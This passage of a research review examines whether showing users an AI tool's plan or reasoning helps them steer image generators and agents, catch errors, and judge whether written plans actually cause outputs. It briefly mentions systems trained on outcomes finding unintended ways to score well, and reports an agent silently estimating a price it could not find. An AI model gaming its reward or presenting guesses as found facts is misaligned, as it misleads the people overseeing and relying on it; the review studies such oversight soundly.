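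But more edits can also mean more work. A plan with eight elements has eight things to adjust, and a tool that produced exactly what the user wanted would need no corrections. The comparison covers edits and comments, not the quality of the finished images, so we don't know whether the extra edits improved them. The same pipeline scored no higher than a plain prompt on two standard benchmarks when it ran without a user, so any improvement would have to come from what people did with the plan.

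*Exploration vs. Fixation* interprets its numbers in the opposite way. When a user describes a change to an image in words, its idea-first system, HAICo, offers menus with several ways to make the change. If the user asks for a cow in a poster to do something different, HAICo might suggest making the cow a friendly mascot, a playful coach or a tour guide.

In a study of 24 people, mostly from computing, participants wrote 1.56 refinement prompts per idea with HAICo and 2.94 with ChatGPT. The study presents the lower number as part of its evidence that refinement was easier to control with HAICo.

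The two findings are compatible because the studies counted different things. The HAICo figure excludes menu choices, and people changed at least one default choice in about three quarters of their refinements. They also explored more ideas with HAICo, an average of 2.88 against 2.04 with ChatGPT. Multiplying the average number of ideas by the average number of refinement prompts per idea gives roughly four and a half refinement prompts per person with HAICo and six with ChatGPT, a smaller relative difference than in prompts per idea.

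The number of edits alone doesn't measure control, since a satisfied user and a frustrated one may make the same number. It would be more informative if researchers also tested whether users can predict what their edits will do and recorded why they stopped editing.

### Anchoring on an early image

People tend to stay close to the first version they see, a habit known as anchoring. Two participants in the ReComposer study showed how this can happen in a chat. The account manager asked for a picture of an employee with a customer but didn't say what the two should look like. The model generated their faces, expressions and uniforms, and the account manager made no more major changes after that, explaining, "I'm just reacting to what it's already created."

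The other participant, a marketing manager, wanted a clay style to match existing advertisements but forgot to put this in the prompt, and the model used an animated style. The manager kept working on the picture and didn't ask for clay until the researchers mentioned it at the end. This may have been due to forgetfulness as much as anchoring, but a planner that asks about style would help in either case.

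A larger experiment provides more systematic evidence. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, asked 60 people to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone first saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. One group then worked without help, another could search Google Images, and a third could generate pictures with Midjourney. The researchers measured fixation as

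features repeated from the example / 14

The Midjourney group repeated more of the example's features than the other groups. They also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the people who worked without help. Some participants moved away from the example but then became attached to one of Midjourney's pictures.

The experiment used Midjourney V4 in 2023, and that model is now several generations old. Better image quality may not reduce fixation and could increase it. *Inkspire (2025)* cites earlier design research in which polished images caused more fixation than rough sketches. Creo begins with a sketch for the same reason.

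HAICo shows users ideas before the finished image, and it was evaluated on the resulting images as well as people's opinions. Participants made posters about topics such as spending less time on phones, and five people rated the posters without knowing which system had produced them. Posters made with HAICo scored 3.22 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.41 for ChatGPT, and each participant's set of posters was more varied. There was no reliable difference in how useful the posters were for promoting the intended behaviour.

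Four of the five raters had taken part in the study. They rated few of their own posters, but they had used both systems and may sometimes have recognized which one a poster came from. The greater novelty also can't be attributed entirely to the participants, because HAICo may have given some of them original ideas. It tells its language model to look for connections in distant subjects such as mythology or internet jokes, and in a separate test without users, this instruction alone made the ideas more varied.

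Suggested choices can also become a new anchor for users. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* studied eight people using a system that asked questions, each with three to five suggested answers, before it generated anything. One participant chose a suggested answer at every step and by the end was no longer sure whether the picture was what they had originally wanted. Another found that the questions interrupted their creative thinking. Users can leave a decision to the model, which gives them fewer choices to make but brings back the hidden assumptions.

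Several people in the ReComposer study were happy to skip questions they had no opinion about. The engineer, for instance, left the colours to the model. A good planner may need to ask each user only about the few decisions that matter to them, and show the rest so that the user can change them later.

### Drawing alongside the model

LACE (Huang, Ning and Cheng, 2025), a tool built into Adobe Photoshop, lets artists work on the picture while the model is generating. It takes snapshots of the canvas and uses them to produce new suggestions in the background. The artist can import a suggestion as a separate layer, keep the parts they like and continue drawing. The edited canvas then becomes the starting point for more suggestions. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how closely the suggestions follow the artist's work.

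Twenty-one people aged 20 to 27 compared this method with two turn-based ones. In the simpler one, each prompt produced a new picture. In the other, each round continued from the numerical representation of the previous picture, but users could steer it only with text. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each method.

Participants rated LACE higher than both alternatives for ownership, usability and whether they considered the result art. One person said that layers let them keep elements they liked from different pictures. Huang, Ning and Cheng report no reliable difference in explainability or in whether the result met expectations.

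The benefit depended on the task. Participants preferred LACE for a gallery scene and an abstract composition, where they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. For a pixel-art city, where many had no clear picture in mind, they preferred to let the model produce a first version and then take turns with it. LACE combined background suggestions, layers and hand editing, so the study doesn't show which of these features participants valued.

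### Ratings from a first session

All of these studies observed people using a tool for the first time, usually for 12 minutes to an hour. A new interface can be confusing, which would make a complicated tool such as ReComposer look worse than it would after a month. It can also be exciting, which would make the tool look better. A single session also can't show whether teachers would, over time, learn which layouts an image model tends to follow or stop checking after a run of correct pictures.

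The groups were also small, and with eight people, one or two enthusiastic users can raise the average number of edits considerably. The difference between ReComposer and chat was statistically significant, but its size could easily change in a larger group. Participants who work for the organization that developed a tool may also judge it more favorably than outsiders would.

The teacher study shows that users' ratings can differ greatly from a tool's accuracy. Only 12% of the images from the prompting tool had the right number of objects, yet 11 of the 24 teachers gave the highest score when asked if they would feel comfortable using its pictures in class. Half gave the layout tool the highest score for matching the number of objects, although 40% of its images were wrong. Some of these teachers may have considered only the pictures they kept, or may have happened to get accurate ones.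 Others may have approved a picture without noticing that it was wrong.

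## Do people catch errors when a language model shows its plan?

People often miss errors in a language model's plan, especially when every step sounds sensible. The teachers who edited layouts could see a missing cupcake box at a glance, but a written plan is harder to check because the reader has to imagine what the program will do at each step and compare that with what they asked for.

Such plans have become common. An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, to complete a task. Many agents list their steps and let the user edit them before acting. Some data analysis tools do the same with the calculations they are about to run. Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The plan or reasoning is the intermediate, and the final output is a set of actions or an answer.

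### The argument for supervising each step

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for this kind of inspection in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They prefer that developers break a system's work into steps that people understand and supervise each step, rather than train and judge the system by its final results. This is partly because some results come too late or are too hard to check, as with a long-range forecast. They also worry that a system trained only on results may find ways to score well that its developers never wanted. Reppert and colleagues applied the idea in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). They split questions about scientific papers into smaller tasks for a language model, looked for the task that had gone wrong and improved it.

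*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives this role to the user. A language model divides a job among several agents and shows the plan as a diagram of connected subtasks. The user can run one subtask, look at its result and ask for changes to that part of the plan without changing the rest.

The argument assumes that people can judge a step more easily than the whole, and that the written steps are the ones that produced the result. The first assumption seems safe for a long calculation, since anyone can check a single multiplication, but it is less safe for a plan. A user with a new question lacks the known answers that a developer can check results against while repeatedly improving a step.

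### An error the reader can see and one they can't

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, had people use AI tools to answer questions about data files. One task was to find the five most highly rated Nivea products in a shop's product list. Suppose the model proposes this plan:

1. Keep the products whose brand is "Nivea".
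2. Sort them by price, from highest to lowest.
3. Show the first five.

A reader who compares the plan with the request will see that step 2 should use the rating. Once they correct it, all three steps look right, but the answer is still wrong. The file contains several Nivea sub-brands, and step 1 leaves them out. The rating column also needs cleaning before a program can sort it properly. A reader would have to open the file to discover either problem, because neither is visible in the wording of the plan.

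### Flawed plans won as much trust as sound ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The analysis covers 248 people who worked online with a GPT-3.5-turbo agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had a known fault. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

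The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all judged the same six plans. The last column of the table comes from the 63 of them who also couldn't correct the actions.

| Task | Fault in the plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 84% | 78% |
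| Book a TV repair | An unnecessary last step | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of people trusted the plans, whether they were flawed or sound. People who could edit the plans were no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

Some of this trust was reasonable. A reader could have judged the credit card and Japan plans correctly and still been wrong about the outcomes. The credit card plan had a fault, but the agent usually got the right result anyway. The Japan plan was sound, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

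The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under step 2 and neatly listed the details of each. But the program turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Most people trusted the plan even though the tutorial had explained this rule.

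He et al. suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organized and covered most of the task. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". GPT-3.5-turbo is now old, and current agents would probably handle most of these tasks. But their remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot, since a better model also writes more convincing plans.

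### Editing can repair a bad plan or spoil a good one

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. In the currency task, editing raised the share of correct outcomes from zero to about 12%. In the alarm task, where the plan was already right, it lowered the share from 92% to 78%. Editing made a reliable difference to the outcome in only these two tasks.

A short calculation shows when editing is worthwhile. Let p be the share of plans that are flawed, d the share of flawed plans that editing rescues, and f the share of sound plans that it ruins. Editing increases the number of correct outcomes only if

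p × d > (1 − p) × f

With d at 12% and f at 14%, as in the currency and alarm tasks, more than half of all plans would have to be flawed for editing to help. The two tasks are extreme cases, so the exact threshold means little. But the formula implies that editing becomes less useful as models improve, unless people learn to leave good plans alone.

Correcting actions during the task helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised correct outcomes from 6% to 23%. At that stage, users could see the itinerary the agent had chosen and compare it with the request. Across all six tasks, 54% of outcomes were correct without user involvement and 56% were correct when users could edit the plan and correct the actions, which is not a reliable difference.

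Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. The 18 participants in the data analysis study were proficient in Python and analysed data regularly. Kazemitabaar and colleagues had altered the tasks so that GPT-4 Turbo always got them wrong without help, and they told participants that finding the mistakes was their job. Each person used three tools:

- a chat that attempted the whole task at once
- a step-by-step tool that showed editable assumptions and code for one step at a time
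- a phase-by-phase tool that showed the assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code

In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished when their answer still contained an error, and the researchers gave them a hint. Participants needed 13 hints with the chat, 10 with the phase-by-phase tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool, but these differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The tools also didn't differ reliably in how long people took or how many tasks they eventually completed.

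Even so, participants felt more in control with the two tools that broke up the task, and found it easier to check the work and fix mistakes. One said that with the chat's fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Others wanted to see a result before they edited anything, because a reasonable plan could still lead to faulty code. Some avoided changing early steps because the program then regenerated everything below and discarded their edits there.

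### Editing a model's reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hippo, a tool that turns a model's long chain of reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete parts of the tree before they see the answer. When the reasoning depends on information about the user that the model lacks, the program pauses and prompts the user for it.

Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an editable block of plain text for another. One of the dilemmas was whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who didn't want help. Participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text. With Hippo, they also felt more aware of the model's assumptions and more confident about their decisions.

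Hippo did not reliably change how satisfied people were with the answer or how cautiously they read it. Seven people became more cautious and seven became less cautious. One of the less cautious people said they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback because they had worked on the reasoning. A dilemma has no correct answer, so the study can't show whether people's extra confidence was justified.

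Participants rarely edited the reasoning unless the program prompted them with a question. Their responses often supplied facts that were unavailable to the model. One participant described how a friend tended to behave in arguments, and the answer included advice for handling that behavior. Inspection is more promising as a way to gather such facts than as a way to find mistakes, because users have better information about their own circumstances than the model has.

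People may also catch errors well when they can check the steps of the reasoning without further information. *Vis-CoT* (2025) describes a tool in which users remove faulty steps from a diagram of the reasoning and add their own. It reports accuracy gains of up to 24 percentage points over non-interactive versions, on tests that include school mathematics problems.

### Is a step easier to judge than the whole?

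*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this more directly by giving people parts of a question to answer instead of the whole. This changed people's accuracy little on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. Splitting up the questions at least avoided this dependence on the model.

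Three small studies of a web-browsing agent suggest why inspecting the steps may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first asked 12 people to have the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed.

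Looking up prices on the web is a sensible step and would look sensible in a summary of the process, but the agent carried it out incorrectly. A person checking a step therefore has to judge both whether it makes sense and whether the agent did it properly. People can often judge the first from the plan alone, but they need evidence, such as the page with the price on it, to judge the second.

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of the agent's finished work. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps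 it followed from the plan seem logical".

Research on fact-checking also supports showing people evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged claims with different kinds of help from a model. When the model's verdict was right, showing them only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it. Some other displays helped more when the model was right but misled people when it was wrong.

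Written reasoning can be especially misleading. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied how tutors and other participants made decisions about tutoring when they received suggestions from an AI system. Adding written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, whereas highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. With the reasoning alone, tutors were wrong in 75% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the other participants in 80%.

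### Prompting people to think harder

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half of them with the new display and half with the agent's ordinary record of its actions. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary record.

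Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but they were more confident when they did so with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The green ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the agent was wrong.

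A tool can also make users answer a question about the plan before they approve it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Everyone saw an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, a third did both, and the fourth only had to click "Proceed".

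The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that considered a failed step accepted it most often. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the people who clicked "Proceed". But in a second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of a correct judgement in the assumptions group were less than half those in the "Proceed" group. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but because the two analyses conflict, it is hard to say whether it helps. Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, though it didn't reliably improve their judgements.

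### What checking costs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, editing the plans increased people's mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The researchers paid for ten minutes beyond the expected 30 when participants both edited the plans and checked the actions. These participants were also less confident in the results than those who did neither. One participant found the planning so difficult that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

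More information can make checking harder. In the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, analysts felt more overwhelmed by the phase-by-phase tool than by the chat. People using the web-browsing agent spent almost four minutes on each answer, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Of the 16 people who tried Hippo, 11 rarely or never looked at a model's reasoning in their normal chatbot use.

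A second model can do some of the checking but also makes mistakes. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses a test in which GPT-4 checked 100 of its own plans for stacking blocks, 45 of which were invalid. It caught seven of the invalid plans and rejected one valid plan. In the notation used above, d is about 16% and f is about 2%. Checking was worthwhile only if avoiding seven failures mattered more than losing one good plan and paying for 100 checks. A newer model might catch more errors, but the same comparison would apply.

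The value of a check also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent in the three studies, requires the user's approval before irreversible actions such as payments. When approving a payment, the user can compare a specific purchase with the original request, and a mistake would be expensive enough to justify the interruption.

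## Is it the user's inspection that helps, or the extra steps?

A pipeline that lets users inspect its plan may give better results because users correct the plan, or because the model works better when it divides the job into steps. Few studies separate these two effects. The evidence so far suggests that a model can do much of the checking against a written prompt by itself but is poor at guessing what the prompt left out.

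In the teacher study, for example, a language model drafted each layout. Measuring what the teachers added would have required rendering the unedited layouts too and counting the objects.

### The comparison that would separate them

A study needs at least three conditions, with the same requests and the same image model:

- **Direct:** the model generates the image from the prompt in one go.
- **Stages alone:** the pipeline makes a plan, accepts it unchanged and renders it.
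- **Stages with a user:** a person can change the plan before the pipeline renders it.

If Q is the average quality of the images, then

Q(stages with user) − Q(direct) = [Q(stages alone) − Q(direct)] + [Q(stages with user) − Q(stages alone)]

The first bracket is the effect of the extra steps, and the second is the effect of the user. A fourth condition, in which people use the direct method and reword their prompts, would show whether inspecting a plan is better than trying again.

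The conditions also need equal computing budgets, because a pipeline often runs the image model several times. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, tested the model Qwen-Image on prompts that combined five to seven concepts, such as objects, colours and positions. A single image met all the requirements for 32.3% of the prompts. Generating 16 separate images and having a second model pick the best raised this to 52.1%. Using the same 16 runs to correct one image step by step raised it to 69.2%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from having more attempts. If the step-by-step method had been compared only with a single image, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the steps.

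The measured benefit of a user's inspection also depends on what researchers score the images against. If they use only the prompt, a user can raise the score by catching mistakes but not by adding a wish that the prompt didn't mention.

### ReComposer without a user

Li, Ren and colleagues ran ReComposer, their planning tool for posters and slides, with nobody editing the plan in the first two conditions. In both, Gemini 3 Pro Image generated the final picture, from either the original prompt or the long prompt that ReComposer had built from its plan.

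| Benchmark | Direct | Planned | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.883 | 0.884 | +0.001 (−0.015 to +0.016) |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (0 to 100) | 60.2 | 56.9 | −3.4 (−4.1 to −2.6) |

GenAI-Bench contains 1,600 prompts that test skills such as counting and comparison, and a model scores how accurately each picture shows its prompt. Planning made no measurable difference to these scores. Qwen-Image-Bench has 1,000 prompts, which are more complex. A grading model marks each picture on about 25 aspects, and a fail counts as 0, a pass as 60 and an excellent result as 100. Falling from a pass to a fail therefore changes the score more than rising from a pass to excellent.

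Many of the failures involved text, and the share of failing marks for text accuracy rose from 23% to 46%. ReComposer makes preview pictures for parts of the plan, such as the background, and these may contain placeholder words. The image model sometimes copied the placeholders into the final picture, either next to the requested words or instead of them. Background text also often came out at low resolution. For a prompt describing a magazine cover with the big title "FORM", the planned version used the word only in a subtitle and added other text. Such a mistake can lower the marks for accuracy, font and layout together.

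Text doesn't explain the whole drop, because the share of marks that were failing also rose from 53% to 69% for animals and from 45% to 58% for objects. These shares are only a rough guide, as the grading model often chose different aspects for the two versions of a picture. When Li, Ren and colleagues compared only the aspects it had marked in both versions, the planned version lost more than half the time on just one aspect.

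Li, Ren and colleagues call the run diagnostic because it removes the user the tool was designed for. Someone making a magazine cover would normally enter the title in the plan and could replace the placeholder. The planner is also meant to ask about missing details, but there was nobody to answer. They therefore treat the scores as a lower bound on the system's performance. That is plausible for text, but they didn't run the benchmarks with a user, and people can make a good plan worse, as some did with the agent that set alarms.

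### A model that inspects its own drafts

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels*, trained a model to do the inspecting itself. They started with BAGEL-7B, a network that can both read and generate text and images. Their version builds a picture by repeating four steps:

1. **Plan:** it writes down what to add or change next and describes the scene.
2. **Sketch:** it draws a new draft.
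3. **Inspect:** it compares the written step with the user's prompt, and the draft with the written step.
4. **Refine:** if it finds a conflict, it writes a correction and redraws the picture.

An unfinished picture is hard to judge. If the prompt asks for a bear hovering above a spoon and the draft contains only a bear, the model may have left out the spoon or may not have drawn it yet. Zhang and colleagues made about 62,000 training examples to train the model to tell these two cases apart.

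About 32,000 of these examples show a picture growing over several steps. A program represented each prompt as a graph of objects, properties and relations, then revealed more of the graph at each step. An image model drew the steps, and GPT filtered the results. Another 15,000 compare a written step with the full prompt. To make them, GPT looked for conflicts in the partly trained model's own attempts and wrote corrections. The last 15,000 compare a picture with its instruction, and two thirds of these pairs don't match.

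The finished model scored 0.83 on GenEval, a benchmark that tests features such as the number, colour and position of objects. The original BAGEL scored 0.77 when Zhang and colleagues ran it, although they also cite a score of 0.79. On WISE, which tests knowledge of subjects such as chemistry and culture, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

They also trained versions without some of the critiques, which helps to separate the effect of drawing in steps from that of inspecting them. These are the scores on four parts of GenEval:

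| Version | Counting | Colours | Position | Matching colours to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BAGEL | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Steps without critiques | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Steps, checking instruction against prompt | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Steps, checking picture against instruction | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Steps with both checks | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

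Drawing in steps accounted for most of the improvement in position. But it made counting much worse, perhaps because each redrawing is another chance to lose or duplicate an object. Having the model check its own picture mainly repaired this damage, bringing the counting score almost back to where it started.

The type of training example also mattered. At first, every step in the training examples only added something to the picture. When Zhang and colleagues included steps that changed, swapped or removed things, the position score of the version without critiques rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Critiques of the model's own mistakes worked slightly better than critiques that a program derived from the graph (0.72 against 0.70 for position), but it is hard to know whether a difference this small is real without margins of error.

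Extra steps did not help a model not trained for them. When GPT-4o planned the steps for the original BAGEL, the GenEval score fell to 0.60, because BAGEL couldn't reliably turn the instructions into a consistent series of drafts. A single round of criticism from GPT-4o gave a score of 0.80.

The overall gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. The trained model went through an average of 2.62 rounds per picture, so it used more computation than a single attempt would. It had also learned from tens of thousands of new pictures. Zhang and colleagues did not train another copy of BAGEL to draw the same finished pictures in a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from training on the new pictures.

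### The closest thing to a three-way test

*T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) reports GenAI-Bench results for all three conditions, though not with people pursuing their own ideas. In its pipeline, a language model interprets the prompt and fills in missing details, an image model draws the picture, and a checker scores the picture and triggers a new version if the score is too low. The image model, FLUX.1-dev, scored 0.745 on the benchmark alone. The pipeline scored 0.813 without a person and 0.839 when human feedback guided the corrections.

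The extra steps contributed 0.068 and the person 0.026. Most of the gain from the extra steps came from interpreting the prompt, since the pipeline still scored 0.805 without the checker but only 0.755 without the interpreter. The interpreter was especially useful for prompts that exclude something. When a prompt asked for a dog without a collar, the interpreter rewrote it to describe a fluffy puppy playing outdoors, so the image model wouldn't focus on the collar.

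ReComposer's planning brought no such gain on the same benchmark, possibly because it used a much better image model, which scored 0.883 on its own and so had less to gain from a clearer prompt.

The human contribution in T2I-Copilot is also limited. People commented on finished drafts of pictures for prompts they hadn't written, so the extra 0.026 reflects how well they check a picture against a text, not what they might have wanted for themselves. Chen and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

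No 2026 study appears to have tested all three conditions with real users. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, come close with a simulated user, a language model that is given the intended result and answers multiple-choice questions about it. On 29 design tasks, such as logos and posters, they measured how similar the generated images were to a reference. The original prompts scored 0.47, automatic rewriting 0.51 and questions 0.61. The margins of error are wide, and on a second set of 30 everyday tasks all the methods scored between 0.66 and 0.68. They then ran a study with 128 people in which one group answered the questions and another wrote their own prompts. The first group rated the match between the images and their intentions 19.8% higher. No group used automatic rewriting, so the study can't separate the effect of answering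 questions from the effect of a better-written prompt.

Research on writing tools has a similar gap. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) compares its pipeline's stories with those of a plain language model and, in a separate study, has 12 writers use the tool and a baseline. The two studies differ in more than the writer's involvement, so comparing their results would not isolate the writer's contribution. *Incipit* (2026) proposes a study, not yet run, that would compare planning with direct generation at an equal budget. A writer would take part in every condition, so the study would not show what the plan achieves without a writer.

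### Checking a prompt and completing it

Models can take over much of the work of comparing a picture with a prompt. In the study by Jaiswal and colleagues, one prompt described a lively flamingo spreading its wings as it danced in a rainforest. The checking model's first instruction was to make the bird more "animated", which made the picture look like a cartoon. The model then went back to the previous version and replaced that instruction with one for spread wings and dancing. It could recover because the prompt described the correct result. In a separate test on 150 prompts, the judgments of the model that graded the final images matched people's 83.4% of the time, close to the 85.3% agreement among people.

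The same check is no help with a detail that the prompt doesn't mention, because any choice will pass. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured how many such details a language model can supply. They took long descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model then wrote a full description, either immediately or after asking a simulated user one question for each missing detail. The table gives the share of missing details that it recovered:

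| Model | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training to ask | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training made the model much better at asking questions but did not improve its guesses. The untrained model recovered little more than a quarter of the details even when someone was available to answer, so the user's knowledge helped only when the model asked questions that elicited it.

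The effect was smaller with real people. Seventy-six participants looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered questions for as long as they liked. The image's similarity to the photograph rose by only 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. Their first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, which left less for the questions to add.

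A system also has to decide which questions are worth asking. Wen and colleagues give each possible question the score

α × H

where α is how much the feature affects the result and H is the uncertainty about the answer. If two answers are equally likely, H is 1 bit, but if one has a probability of 90%, it is only 0.47. The probabilities come from a language model's guesses about what users want. A model that is almost certain that a wedding cake should be white may therefore never ask about its colour, even if this particular user wants a blue one.

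Both tests with simulated users assume that the answer already exists. In ReComposer's user study, however, a designer making a technical diagram had not chosen between a flat drawing and an isometric one, which shows objects at an angle. The designer realized that a flat drawing would be better, and changed the plan, only after seeing the model assume an isometric design. A model checking its own work would have had no reason to reject the isometric version, and the designer might have answered differently if asked earlier.

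## Do visible intermediate steps explain the output?

A visible step explains a feature of the output only if it helped to cause that feature, and many steps that look like causes are not. In the ReComposer study, a designer saw from the plan that the model had assumed an isometric drawing. This does not establish that the plan made the drawing isometric, because a plan can contain the right word without affecting the picture. In recent experiments, changing a colour in a written plan usually changed the picture, while changing a number usually did not.

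### The edit test

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls written reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Readers can't establish this by reading the steps, because a model may derive both a plan and a picture from the same prompt, and the two could then agree even if the plan didn't affect the picture. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which deals with robots that write out their reasoning before they move, therefore distinguishes between faithfulness that researchers judge from the written steps alone and faithfulness that they establish by changing a step.

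The edit test does the latter. A researcher changes the intermediate, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose the teacher's layout has two cupcake boxes on each of three trays, the picture shows six cupcakes, and someone explains that there are six because the layout has six boxes. The test would go as follows:

1. Save the layout, the prompt, the seed and all the settings.
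2. Delete one box from the middle tray and write down the prediction, which is five cupcakes with only one on the middle tray.
3. Render the picture again from the same seed and count.
4. Go back to the original layout, make an edit that shouldn't affect the count, such as a new colour for a tray, and render that too.
5. Repeat all of this with other seeds.

The harmless edit is a control. Any edit can have side effects, as with SLayR's layouts, so if recolouring a tray also changes the count, a new count is weak evidence that the intermediate step explains the output. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses the same design for arithmetic problems, comparing an edit that changes a value with a "placebo" edit that preserves the meaning.

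The size of the effect is

E = P(new value | edited) − P(new value | original)

If 2 of 20 pictures show five cupcakes before the deletion and 14 of 20 do after it, E is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 accounts for the pictures that would have had five cupcakes without the deletion.

In the teachers' layout tool, the image model also receives the word problem. If the picture still has six cupcakes after the deletion, the number may have come from the words "3 trays of 2". To check, the researcher would have to change the word problem and keep the layout the same. This ambiguity doesn't arise with the drawing program, because the number can only come from its description.

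### Which parts of a written plan reach the picture

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, ran this test on three image generators that write a plan before drawing. The first was BAGEL, which Zhang and colleagues later taught to draw in steps. The second was T2I-R1, which learned to plan through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. The third used the language model Qwen3-8B to write the plan and a separate image model, SDXL, to draw the picture.

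The experiment used 20 scenes, each with a vague prompt, such as "a photo of a tidy kitchen counter, daylight", and a plan that supplied four details. Each edit changed one detail while the seeds stayed fixed, and another model answered a question about each picture. The table gives the effect E of each edit, from 60 pictures per entry.

| Change to the plan | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B and SDXL |
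|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Number of objects, from two to five | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Which object is on the left | 0.20 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| An absent object becomes present | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

If a plan specifies six cupcakes with pink icing and one of these generators produces pink icing, the plan is probably a faithful explanation of the color. It probably doesn't explain the number of cupcakes, even if the picture happens to have six.

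The failures come mostly from the image models and only partly from planning. When Xu and colleagues moved the same sentences into the prompt, BAGEL drew exactly two objects in 43% of cases, compared with 18% when nothing mentioned a number. Asking for an object to be absent backfired in both places. BAGEL left the object out 83% of the time when the prompt didn't mention it, but only 73% when the prompt ruled it out.

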